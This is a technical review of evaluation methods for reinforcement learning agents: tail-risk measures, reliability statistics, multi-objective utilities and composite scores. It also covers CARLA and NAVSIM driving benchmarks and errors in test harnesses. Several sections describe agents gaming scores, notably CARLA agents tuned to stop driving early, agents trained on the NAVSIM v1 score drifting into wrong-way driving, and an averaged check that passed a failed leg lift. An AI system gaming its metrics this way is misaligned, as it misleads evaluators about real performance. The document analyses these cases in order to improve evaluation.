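Papers write the fraction of worst cases in two ways. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses 0.1 for the worst 10% of episodes, whereas *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) uses a confidence level, so its 0.95 means the worst 5%.

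Ties can also change the result. Suppose a robot has ten violations on each of 5 trips and none on the other 95. Its worst ten trips are the five bad ones and five clean ones, which average 5 violations per trip. Some papers instead average every case at or beyond the cut-off value. Here the tenth-worst trip has no violations, so all 100 trips qualify and the average is 0.5. The formula above avoids this problem because it always takes exactly $k$ trips.

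Estimating CVaR takes many rollouts, because the average of the worst tenth of 100 episodes uses only ten of them. If a disaster happens in 1% of episodes, there is a 37% chance that 100 rollouts contain none.

### Agents that meet a cost limit on average

Tetteh and Fleming measured the worst tenth of episodes for five standard safe-learning algorithms. The table shows their results on PointGoal1, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a simple robot drives to goals among hazards. The cost limit is 25, and each value is an average over three training runs (four for PPO-Lagrangian), with 100 test episodes per run.

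| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Mean cost in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

CPO is the only algorithm whose average cost is within the limit, so it would rank first under the usual rule. However, three of the four algorithms it beats have milder worst cases and earn almost nine times its return. The worst tenth of episodes accounts for about 73% of CPO's total cost, compared with 23% for TRPO-Lagrangian. CPO's agents usually incur a low cost, perhaps because they do so little, but occasionally accumulate a very large one.

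None of the five algorithms met the cost limit in the worst tenth, either on this task or on two others where Tetteh and Fleming tested some of them. Costs in the worst tenth were 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

Costs can't be negative, so the worst tenth of episodes can't average more than ten times the overall mean. This bound is a useful check on published numbers. On another task (PointPush1), Tetteh and Fleming's own method had a mean cost of 20, within the cost limit, and a worst-tenth mean of 204. They report a ratio of 10.2, which exceeds the maximum, presumably because they divided rounded numbers. A ratio this close to ten means practically all the cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes.

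Training against the tail does not always help. On the navigation task PointGoal1, Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stronger penalties, some of them aimed at the worst episodes. Return fell towards zero while the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130. On simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods kept the worst tenth within the limit and still earned a good return. Safe episodes with a high return were common on the running tasks but rare or absent on the navigation tasks, which may explain the different results. However, all the successes were running tasks and all the failures were navigation tasks, so the cause could be some other difference between the two.

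Two measures of bad episodes can also disagree. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) compares three neural network designs for defending a computer network. The design with the best return over its worst tenth of episodes (−5,864) also had the most catastrophes, which are episodes with a high average alert level, at 3.5%. The other two had worse returns on that measure (−6,108 and −6,226) but catastrophe rates of 1.0% and 1.5%. Those two rates come from one catastrophe in 100 episodes and three in 200, so the ranking by catastrophes is uncertain. Still, someone who cares about a specific disaster should count it directly.

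### The lower confidence bound

CVaR ignores everything outside the tail. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, propose a score that combines average performance with spread:

$$\text{LCB}(\pi) = P_\pi - \alpha\,\sigma_\pi$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the policy's mean return, and $\sigma_\pi$ is the spread of its returns between rollouts, measured by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of a return from the median return. The evaluator chooses $\alpha$, which is unrelated to the fraction in CVaR. With $\alpha = 0$ the score is the mean return, and larger values favour consistency.

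The experiments covered four algorithms on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, with ten seeds and 256 rollouts per policy. Two of these, SAC and TD3, are standard methods. Evolution strategies (ES) tries random changes to the network's weights and moves towards those that raise the return. R-ES is a version of ES that also penalises spread. The table shows the results for Ant when the starting state varies.

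| Measure | SAC | TD3 | ES | R-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 7,269 | 4,796 | 5,306 | 5,156 |
| Spread (MAD) | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Lower confidence bound, $\alpha$ = 2,000 | 3,646 | 2,394 | 4,627 | 4,865 |

SAC has the highest mean, and R-ES has the highest lower confidence bound at $\alpha = 2{,}000$. That value of $\alpha$ means the evaluator would give up 2,000 points of return to reduce the spread by one point, which hardly anyone would want to do. SAC's returns typically vary by less than two points around a mean of more than 7,000, and SAC would stay ahead of R-ES until $\alpha$ reached roughly 1,300.

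When noise affected the robot's actions, SAC's spread rose to 119, compared with 0.55 for R-ES, and the ranking would flip at an $\alpha$ of about 17. An $\alpha$ that high is a more plausible preference, though still a very cautious one. With noisy observations there was no trade-off between mean and spread, because R-ES had both the highest mean (4,644, against −184 for SAC) and the smallest spread. An evaluator who uses the score should report the value of $\alpha$ at which the ranking changes, so that readers can judge whether their own would be higher or lower.

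The choice of MAD is a more serious problem. Flageat and colleagues motivate their score with a robot that cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the other 15%. Suppose a superb breakfast is worth 100 and a burnt one 0, and a second robot always cooks a breakfast worth 85. Both robots have a mean of 85. More than half of the first robot's breakfasts are worth exactly its median of 100, so its MAD is 0, the same as the second robot's. Their lower confidence bounds are therefore equal for every $\alpha$.

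MAD is designed to ignore outliers, but burnt breakfasts are the outliers the owner cares about. The standard deviation, which Flageat and colleagues also tried, would be about 36 for the first robot and 0 for the second, but it penalises unusually good episodes as much as bad ones. The worst-tenth average is 0 for the first robot and 85 for the second, which is probably what the owner wants to know.

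### Spread between runs and over training

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measure both typical spread and worst cases for each source of variation. For typical spread they use the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The IQR leaves out the tails, so they use conditional value at risk (CVaR) to measure the worst cases.

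| Source of variation | Typical spread | Worst cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts of one policy | IQR of the rollouts' returns | CVaR of the rollouts' returns |
| Training runs | IQR of the runs' smoothed scores at the same point in training | CVaR of the runs' final scores |
| Time within one run | IQR of the changes between evaluations, in a sliding window | CVaR of those changes, and CVaR of the drawdown |

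The drawdown is how far the current score is below the highest score so far. If successive evaluations give 10, 30, 27, 24 and 21, the largest single drop is 3 but the drawdown reaches 9. A slow decline like this would be easy to miss in the step-to-step changes. Using changes instead of raw scores also avoids counting steady improvement as instability.

Chan and colleagues applied the measures to five algorithms on simulated robot tasks, with 30 training runs per task. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance, at about the same level, but SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training. After training, the performance of both varied relatively widely between rollouts. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow had significantly better median performance than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence*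 later adapted some of these measures to network defence.

Many papers don't report variation between runs. *SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers on reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found no discussion of multiple training runs or variance in 38 of them.

Papers that do report variation often choose a measure that understates it. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 tasks. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the PPO runs failed, but the band of one standard deviation around the mean excluded them.

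Suppose 70 training runs score 800 and 30 score 0. The mean is 560 and the standard deviation is about 367, so a band of one standard deviation either side of the mean runs from 193 to 927 and leaves out all 30 failures. A confidence interval for the mean is worse for showing spread, because it describes how precisely the researchers know the mean and shrinks as they add runs. With these 100 runs, it would cover roughly 490 to 630, a range that contains none of the scores.

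Tanaka and Mahmood recommend measuring spread as the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, expressed as a percentage of the range of possible scores. In the invented example, these percentiles are 0 and 800, so the interval between them includes both groups. They used this measure to compare TD-MPC, an algorithm that plans using a learned model of its environment, with its successor, TD-MPC2. Over the last 100,000 steps of training, TD-MPC2 had a slightly higher mean (48.7% against 48.1%), but TD-MPC had a higher 5th percentile (41.6% against 38.7%) and a smaller spread (10.5% against 17.5%). A team that can do only one training run has good reason to prefer TD-MPC.

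A small spread can also mean that every run failed. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore computed this spread on only 21 of the 48 tasks in the comparison. They left out tasks where at least one algorithm's 95th-percentile run scored below 200 out of 1,000. Estimating the percentiles also takes many runs, because with five seeds the 5th percentile is close to the worst run's score.

### Applying a utility before or after averaging

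A utility function turns the outcomes of an episode, such as parcels delivered and violations committed, into a single number for how good they are. The evaluator can apply it to each episode and then average, or average the outcomes first and apply it once:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(\mathbf{G})\bigr] \qquad \text{or} \qquad u\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\bigr)$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ is the list of totals for one episode. Researchers call the left expression expected scalarised returns (ESR) and the right one scalarised expected returns (SER). The two are equal if the utility is a weighted sum, but they can differ if it contains a limit.

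Suppose robots A and B each deliver two parcels per trip. A commits one violation on every trip, while B commits ten on every tenth trip and none on the others. A trip is worth its number of parcels if it has at most one violation, and nothing otherwise. Both robots average two parcels and one violation per trip, so applying this utility to the averages gives each a score of 2. Applying it to each trip and then averaging gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1.8, because B's tenth trip is worth nothing. If the limit is zero violations, the per-trip scores average 0 for A and still 1.8 for B. The evaluator therefore has to choose the limit as carefully as the order of averaging.

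*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* recommends averaging before applying the utility when the same user runs the policy many times and the results add up, and applying the utility first when each episode affects someone different, such as a patient who gets only one course of treatment. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives the example of a commuter who needs to be at work on time every day, so a good average journey time is not enough. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) adds the option of applying the utility at every time step, which makes sense when a combination is dangerous at that moment, such as high speed close to a pedestrian.

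Per-episode utilities are awkward for training because most algorithms rely on splitting a return into the immediate reward and the value of what follows, and a utility with a limit doesn't split that way. Evaluators don't have this problem because they can compute the utility after the rollout finishes.

### Equal averages and different episodes in Craftax

The four ways of training ethical agents that looked interchangeable on means alone come from an experiment in Craftax, an open-ended survival game. In its main task, No Killing, the agent must not kill passive creatures. An agent without this restriction had a return of 37.1 and killed at least one creature in 95% of episodes. The researchers compared four remedies:

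- a fixed penalty for each violation, which also ends the episode;
- a weighted sum of game reward and violations, with a range of weights;
- a Lagrangian method with a budget for the mean number of violations;
- a per-episode utility (ESR), which sets a budget of violations for every episode separately.

Reducing violations to almost zero lowered every method's return by between five and six points. With looser settings, the methods all fell on the same curve of mean return against mean violations. The researchers then examined about 2,400 episodes from each of three agents with similar returns.

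| Measure | Per-episode utility | Lagrangian | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 34.2 | 34.3 | 35.3 |
| Episodes with more than one violation | 0.4% | 1.3% | 13.8% |
| Mean violations in the worst tenth | 1.04 | 1.14 | 2.20 |

Mean return and mean violations can't show this difference because both are totals over time steps. They depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state, not on which steps belong to the same episode. Moving a violation from one episode to another therefore leaves both means, and any weighted sum of them, unchanged. The move can change CVaR and per-episode utilities because they add up each episode before averaging.

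The weighted-sum agent's 13.8% partly reflects more violations overall, because that agent was further along the shared curve. It earned about one point more and had nearly twice the violation rate per step of the other two (0.0030, against 0.0017 and 0.0016). A stricter weighting gives a fairer comparison. The agent trained with it had a lower return than the per-episode agent (32.9) and still a slightly worse tail (1.18). The Lagrangian agent closely matches the per-episode agent on both means, and the gap between them is real but small, at about nine episodes in a thousand.

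The per-episode agent's advantage seems to come from its objective rather than from its ability to observe a running total of what it had accumulated, because giving the weighted-sum agent the same information did not improve its tail performance. Meeting the one-violation budget in nearly every episode did not reduce return any more than meeting it on average.

The gap was wider in a second task, Sustainability, which forbids over-harvesting. At a return of about 34.5, the per-episode agent had more than one violation in 10% of episodes and the Lagrangian agent in 55%. But one training run collapsed, and the per-episode agent had little incentive to use up its budget. A third task, which forbids striking first, was uninformative because even the unrestricted agent almost never struck first.

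A different way of counting violations could have hidden the whole effect. Some counters latch, switching from 0 to 1 at the first violation and staying there until the episode ends. Each of the three agents in the table killed something in about half of its episodes or more, so with a latching counter the worst tenth of episodes would average exactly 1 for all of them. Ending the test episode at the first violation would give the same result. The Craftax harness avoided this by counting every violation to the end of every episode.

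The study used three seeds and one environment, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other tasks. Its tables also give different figures for how often the per-episode agent committed any violation, with 48% of episodes in the first and 56% in the second. The second table gives 48% for the Lagrangian agent, so it is unclear whether the two agents differ on this measure. The discrepancy doesn't affect the shares of episodes over the budget.

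### When the mean is the right target

Some costs can be offset across episodes. If a robot delivery company pays for electricity by the month, a trip that uses 20% more energy than planned does no harm when the next one uses 20% less. The same is true of network bandwidth and tyre wear. For such costs the mean is the right measure, and a Lagrangian method that limits it is a simple and sensible choice. A limit on every trip would make the robot refuse long deliveries that the monthly budget could easily cover. That limit would need a different justification, such as the risk of the battery running out before the robot got home.

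## Combining several measures into one score

An evaluator may have a success rate, a violation rate and a worst-tenth average for every agent, with a different agent ahead on each. To choose one agent to deploy, or to rank many on a leaderboard, the evaluator needs a rule for combining the measures. Each rule depends on an assumption about how much strength on one measure makes up for weakness on another.

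### Three robots under five rules

The table applies five common rules to three invented delivery robots. A "clean" trip is one without a safety violation.

| | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips on time | 95% | 70% | 30% | |
| Clean trips | 50% | 70% | 98% | |
| Trips both on time and clean | 48% | 45% | 29% | |
| **Weighted sum** of the first two rates, equal weights | 72.5% | 70% | 64% | A |
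| **Product** of the first two rates | 47.5% | 49% | 29.4% | B |
| **Gate:** no credit for a trip with a violation | 48% | 45% | 29% | A |
| **Constraint:** at least 95% clean trips, then most on time | Out | Out | 30% | C |
| **Trade-off curve** | Stays | Stays | Stays | None |

In a weighted sum, one point of punctuality is always worth the same number of points of safety. Here A scores highest if punctuality gets more than about 44% of the weight, C if it gets less than about 41%, and B only if it gets an amount in between.

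In a product, relative changes matter, so halving one rate cancels out doubling the other. If either rate is zero, the total is zero. Products therefore favour balanced agents like B. The Crafter score is a modified product.

Using a gate means assuming that no amount of performance makes up for a violation. The simplest example is the safe success rate. The gate has to be applied to each trip before averaging. Multiplying the on-time rate by the violation-free rate ranks B above A, even though A has more trips that are both on time and free of violations.

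With a constraint, being safer than the limit requires doesn't improve an agent's rank, except possibly to break ties. C wins even though it is late on 70% of its trips. A trade-off curve avoids all these assumptions by leaving the choice to the reader.

### The CARLA driving score

The public leaderboard for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, tests agents on long routes through simulated towns. Its main measure, the driving score, is the average of the agent's scores over all routes. Each route's score is the percentage of the route completed, $R$, multiplied by an infraction penalty, $P$, which starts at 1 and falls with each infraction.

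CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* gave each type of infraction $j$ a factor $p_j$ and multiplied the factors together, once for each of the $n_j$ times it happened. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the current rules, use coefficients $c_j$ instead:

$$P_{2.0} = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}, \qquad P_{2.1} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j}$$

| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | $P$ after five, 2.0 | $P$ after five, 2.1 |
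|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle and exceeding a scenario's time limit each carry the same penalty as running a red light, and driving too slowly carries up to that penalty. Distance driven off-road earns no credit.

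A car that completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6 under the old rules and 80 / (1 + 0.7 + 0.4) = 38.1 under the new ones. The formulas are a better check on a harness than CARLA's sample output, which gives a penalty of 0.8 for a route with one red light. The correct value is 0.70 under the old rules and 0.71 under the new ones.

The two versions nearly agree on a single infraction but diverge as infractions accumulate. Under the old rules, this made it profitable to stop driving. Suppose that an agent's infractions multiply its penalty by $I$ for every kilometre it drives. If it drives a fraction $x$ of a route of $L$ kilometres, it scores about

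$$S(x) = 100\,x\,I^{Lx}$$

Setting the slope to zero gives the best place to stop:

$$x^* = -\frac{1}{L \ln I}$$

A car that runs one stop sign per kilometre has $I = 0.8$. On a 10 km route, its score peaks at $x^* = 0.45$. If the car stops there, it scores 16.5 points, compared with 10.7 for finishing the route.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, analysed this flaw and calculated that stopping early raises the score whenever $I$ is below 0.907. The model above gives the same threshold. The score peaks before the end of the route if $I < e^{-1/L}$, and with their route length of 10.295 km, $e^{-1/10.295}$ is 0.907. They also give the average length of the validation routes as 12.39 km, which would raise the threshold to 0.922. Equivalently, stopping early raises the score if the penalty for the full route would be below $1/e$,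 or 0.37. Two collisions with vehicles are enough (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36).

Their agent, TransFuser++ (TF++), learned by imitating a rule-based driver. Its estimated $I$ was 0.43, far below the threshold, so the best stopping point was 1.18 km into the route. Because the inputs were estimates, the researchers made the car stop after 1.5 km instead. On the validation routes, stopping early cut the average route completion from 68.5% to 11.5% but raised the driving score from 0.96 to 5.10.

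The model gets the direction right but not the size. It predicts a score of about 0.2 for driving on to 68.5%, a fifth of what Zimmerlin and colleagues measured. This is probably because routes differ in difficulty and a few fairly clean ones contribute most of the average score.

Competitors then had a new setting to tune, the distance at which the agent stops. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SimLingo*, submitted an early version of their agent to the official server with different stopping distances. It scored 4.49 with a stop at 1,800 m, 6.87 at 2,100 m and 6.35 at 2,400 m, and they conclude that the distance has a big impact on the score. Repeat submissions weaken the evidence for this. The same agent scored 6.9, 5.5 and 5.3 in three submissions at 2,100 m, and 6.4, 6.3 and 4.8 in three at 2,400 m. The two longer distances are indistinguishable, and the single result at 1,800 m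 is only a little below the worst of the other six.

### Two repairs

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a normalised driving score, which multiplies route completion by the penalty per kilometre:

$$\hat S(x) = 100\,x\,I$$

If the infraction rate is constant, this score rises linearly with $x$, so driving on always increases it. Each infraction on a long route also lowers the score much less. One collision with a vehicle in 10 km gives $I = 0.6^{1/10} = 0.95$, a loss of only 5 points. To keep scores in the old range, every penalty factor was multiplied by 0.2. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) adopted the measure for long routes and reports that, with this change, TF++ scores 4.94 when it drives on. Multiplying the published averages suggests a score of only about 2 when it stops early.

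CARLA chose the other formula for Leaderboard 2.1, which replaced version 2.0 in March 2025. The announcement says that participants had been looking for the best moment to stop instead of trying to finish, and advises against comparing scores between the two versions. If an agent's infractions add $c$ per kilometre to the sum in the denominator, its score is

$$S(x) = \frac{100\,x}{1 + cLx}$$

which also rises all the way to the end. The car that runs a stop sign every kilometre now scores 21 for stopping at 45% and 29 for finishing.

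Both repairs assume that infractions come at a steady rate. A car that has driven 90% of a route cleanly has 90 points under the 2.1 rules. If it then finishes the route but hits a pedestrian, it gets 50. An agent that could recognise a dangerous junction near the end would still score higher by stopping in front of it.

The new formula also penalizes very bad driving lightly. A car that finishes its route but hits ten pedestrians scores 9.1, compared with 0.1 under the old formula. A car that drives 9.1% of the route and then stops, without hitting anyone, also scores 9.1, though few people would consider the two equally good.

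"Driving score" can also be calculated differently. Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, leaves slow driving out of the product and reports it separately. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 with slow driving in the product and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's rules, which also relax the time limit.

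The same study mixes up versions of the score. The agent SafeDrive ranks third of eight on the NAVSIM benchmark but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to caution, which they say triggers penalties for slow driving and timeouts. But their comparison uses the version of the score without the slow-driving penalty. SafeDrive also makes more progress on NAVSIM than two of the agents that overtake it in the Bench2Drive ranking, so caution is not a convincing explanation.

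### Gates multiplied by an average

NAVSIM and nuPlan, two benchmarks built from recordings of real traffic, combine gates with a weighted average. NAVSIM tests a four-second driving plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, give the parts of its score, which combine as

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

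$NC$ is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits one static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 otherwise. $DAC$ is 1 if the car stays on drivable ground and 0 if any corner leaves it. In the average, $TTC$ is 1 if the car is always more than 0.9 seconds from a collision, $EP$ is the car's progress as a share of what a good planner could safely achieve, and $C$ is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within limits.

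*Driving on Registers* (2026) explains the split by noting that breaking a gated rule makes the whole score zero, while the terms in the average can compensate for one another. The choice of gates therefore matters more than the weights. A car that starts at rest and never moves can score 7/12, or 0.58, and so can one that makes full progress but has a near miss. nuPlan has a gate for making progress, so the stationary car would score zero there.

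| Benchmark | Gates | Weights in the average |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | Collisions, drivable area | Time to collision 5, progress 5, comfort 2 |
| NAVSIM v2 | Collisions, drivable area, driving direction, traffic lights | Time to collision 5, progress 5, lane keeping 2, two comfort measures 2 each |
| nuPlan | Collisions, drivable area, driving direction, making progress | Time to collision 5, progress 5, speed limit 4, comfort 2 |

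The nuPlan row comes from *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), and the NAVSIM v2 row comes from *FlowR2A* (2026). NAVSIM v2 also has a hard two-stage test, which multiplies the scores from the two stages (*DriveFuture*, 2026). An agent that scores 0.6 in each stage therefore gets 0.36 overall.

NAVSIM v1 records whether the car drives in the correct direction but gives this measure zero weight in its combined score. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested the consequences with 42 pairs of plans. Each pair consisted of a plan that followed the route and a copy of it shifted sideways into oncoming lanes. The shifted plans drove an average of 8.8 m the wrong way, but their average score differed from that of the original plans by only 0.00002.

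Training an agent on a combined score can worsen behavior that the score leaves out. A version of the driving agent ReCogDrive that used the NAVSIM v1 score as its reward raised that score from 0.863 to 0.905, while its direction compliance fell from 0.980 to 0.967. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the same plans with the v2 formula, the gain shrank from 0.042 to 0.019. For another agent, DiffusionDrive, a gain of 0.029 between versions shrank to 0.003, which was within the margin of error. Direction compliance does not always fall, since a third agent, NoRD, trained on the v1 score and improved on both measures.

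A term's official weight can also overstate its influence. Comfort makes up a sixth of the NAVSIM v1 score, but agents failed it only 0.14% of the time in the evaluations by Zhu and colleagues. A term that agents nearly always pass adds almost the same amount to every score, so it hardly affects the ranking. Wang and colleagues found that multiplying just the collision, drivable area and progress terms predicted the Bench2Drive ranking as well as the full formula did, although with eight agents this is only suggestive.

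Gates also make the separate parts of the score harder to interpret. NAVSIM sets progress to zero when a plan fails a gate, so average progress can rise just because more plans pass. This happened with NoRD, whose pass rate rose by about 11 percentage points after training. Its reported progress went up even though its plans were slower and shorter. *PlanWAM* (2026) also points out that readers can't recompute the total from the average parts, because the harness combines the parts in each scene before averaging.

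### Trade-off curves

One agent Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. An evaluator can discard dominated agents without choosing any weights. The remaining agents form the Pareto front, and plotting them gives the trade-off curve.

Some training methods produce a set of agents with different trade-offs. To compare such sets, researchers usually score each one by its hypervolume. With two measures, each agent is a point, and it covers the rectangle between itself and a reference point that represents poor performance. The hypervolume is then the total area covered, with overlaps counted once.

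Suppose method X produces two agents that score (2, 1) and (1, 3), where higher is better on both measures. Against the origin, their rectangles have areas of 2 and 3 and overlap by 1, so the hypervolume is 4. Method Y produces a single agent at (2, 2), which also has a hypervolume of 4. The tie depends entirely on the reference point:

| Reference point | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 10 | 9 |
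| (0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.75 | 2.25 |

A distant reference point favours sets with extreme agents, and a close one favours compromises. An evaluator should fix the reference point before seeing the results and base it on a meaningful threshold, such as the worst performance anyone would accept.

Changing units, for example from metres to kilometres, multiplies every hypervolume by the same number and doesn't change the ranking, provided the reference point is converted too. Other rescalings can change it. With the origin as the reference point, Y beats X by 2.83 to 2.73 if we take the square root of the second measure, but X beats Y by 10 to 8 if we square it. Reporting kilometres per collision instead of collisions per kilometre is another such rescaling, and neither version is obviously right.

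Expected utility replaces the area with an average over possible users. Each user has a weight $w$ for the first measure and $1-w$ for the second, and picks the agent in the set $\mathcal{S}$ that suits them best:

$$\text{EU}(\mathcal{S}) = \mathbb{E}_w\Bigl[\max_{(v_1, v_2) \in \mathcal{S}} \bigl(w v_1 + (1-w) v_2\bigr)\Bigr]$$

If all weights from 0 to 1 are equally likely, X scores 2.17 and Y scores 2. If every user gives the first measure at least half the weight, with all such weights equally likely, X drops to 1.83 and Y stays at 2. The result still depends on an assumption, but people can argue about this one, because a robot company may have some idea of how much its customers care about speed, while nobody has an intuition about where a reference point should go. For users with a hard limit on violations, the evaluator can also replace the weighted sum in the formula with a utility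 that drops to zero beyond that limit.

### One number or a small table

Ranking entries on a leaderboard requires a single score, as does automatically choosing which of an agent's 200 saved versions to keep. Publishing the formula in advance also stops researchers from choosing whichever measure favours their agent. It makes the trade-off between measures explicit, so others can criticise it. For example, CARLA's stopping problem was found because the formula was public and simple enough to analyse.

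A single score discards too much information for a decision about a particular agent. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of TF++ under the 2.1 formula, using CARLA's validation routes because the official test server was inactive. Two of the versions received an estimate of collision risk, one of them from a model trained to pinpoint when the danger occurs.

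| Version of TF++ | Route completed | Collisions per km | Infraction penalty | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 39.3% | 1.647 | 0.182 | 4.442 |
| Further training, no risk signal | 38.6% | 1.730 | 0.183 | 4.380 |
| Further training, basic risk signal | 36.2% | 1.871 | 0.187 | 4.440 |
| Further training, well-timed risk signal | 41.9% | 1.609 | 0.217 | 5.069 |

The released version and the one with the basic signal have nearly the same driving score, but the basic-signal version has 14% more collisions per kilometre, so someone choosing between them would want to see the collision rate too. The basic-signal version even has the better infraction penalty (0.187 against 0.182, where higher is better), probably because it covered less distance and the 2.1 formula counts infractions per route.

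The version with the well-timed signal has the best average in every column, although the averages come from only three runs. It therefore dominates the other three versions and ranks first under any sensible formula, whatever the weights. An evaluator should check for dominance before designing a formula, because there may be no trade-off to settle.

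## Errors introduced by the test procedure and the simulator

Before combining measures, an evaluator has to check that each number is right. A harness can compute a sensible measure with no bug in the formula and still get it wrong because of when it resets the robots, which version of the policy it runs or what it averages over. Suppose single rollouts vary with variance $\sigma^2$ and the procedure shifts results by a bias $b$. The expected squared error of a mean over $N$ independent rollouts is

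$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

Running more rollouts reduces only the sampling error. Confidence intervals also reflect only sampling error, so a large biased test gives a narrow interval around the wrong value.

### A push test that got the order backwards

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes several such errors from training a simulated humanoid robot with PPO. The robot was 1.91 m tall and weighed 69 kg. Training had four stages and took about 14 hours on a laptop.

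To test the robot's balance, the harness started many copies at the same moment, waited a fixed time, and then pushed them all by suddenly changing their velocity. A 0.5 m/s push from one side made 88% of the copies fall, but a 2.0 m/s push from the same side made only 50% fall. The robot also seemed much weaker on one side than on the other.

The cause was the timing. A walking robot repeats its movements every step cycle and is easier to knock over at some points in the cycle than at others. Robots that start together stay in step, so the push reached all of them at the same point, $\phi_0$. With more robots, the measured fall rate $\hat p$ approaches the rate at that point instead of the average over a cycle of length $P$:

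$$\hat p \to p(\text{fall} \mid \phi_0) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \frac{1}{P}\int_0^P p(\text{fall} \mid \phi)\, d\phi$$

With 32 robots, the standard error of an 88% fall rate is about 6 percentage points. Using 3,200 robots would reduce it to 0.6 points, but the estimate would still describe a single moment of the step. A significance test can also support the wrong ranking. If the harness used 32 robots per push, the two rates correspond to 28 and 16 falls, and Fisher's exact test finds the difference significant, with a p-value of about 0.0025.

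Bora then pushed each robot at a random time within a one-second window, which is longer than a step cycle. The table gives the corrected share of robots that fell, pooled over four directions.

| Push | Walking at 0.6 m/s | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 3% | 10% |
| 1.0 m/s | 27% | 38% |
| 1.5 m/s | 35% | 44% |
| 2.0 m/s | 47% | 62% |

Falls now increase with the strength of the push, and the difference between left and right has disappeared. The percentages are consistent with 32 robots per direction, or 128 in total. If so, 3% is four falls, and even if all four came from pushes in one direction, the fall rate for that direction would be only 12.5%.

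The window should ideally last a whole number of cycles. If a cycle took 0.8 seconds, a one-second window would cover a quarter of the cycle twice and the rest once.

### Good statistics for missing behaviour

Bora also tried to teach the robot to lift one leg. During training, PPO adds random noise to the actions so that the agent explores. With this noise, the foot reached 61% to 69% of its target height, but without it the robot never lifted the foot. The noise had tipped the foot onto its toe, which raised its centre of mass while the foot still carried about 360 N, roughly half the robot's weight. More training rollouts would only have measured the effect of the noise more precisely. Bora solved this by evaluating the policy without noise and counting height only while the foot carries less than 1 N.

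However, turning off randomness is not always right. The imitation policy that Xu and colleagues tested in a simulated city succeeded far more often when it sampled its actions, so an evaluator should run a policy the way it will run in use.

Averaging hid another failed leg lift. The training program made the motion more demanding whenever the tracking error, averaged over ten joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians. The hip of the lifting leg missed its target by 59°, or 1.03 radians, but the logged average was only 0.06 to 0.07. One joint in ten that misses by 1.03 radians for 30% of the motion adds just

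$$\frac{1.03 \times 0.3}{10} \approx 0.03$$

The hip alone could exceed the threshold only by missing its target by more than 8 radians, which is over a full turn. The check passed all seven times it ran, which was about as often as the program allowed. Adding a rule against falling didn't help, because a robot that keeps both feet on the ground doesn't fall. Bora recommends using the largest error among the joints that the motion moves, along with a direct test that the foot has left the ground. Logging how often a check fails is also useful, since a check that never fails gives no information.

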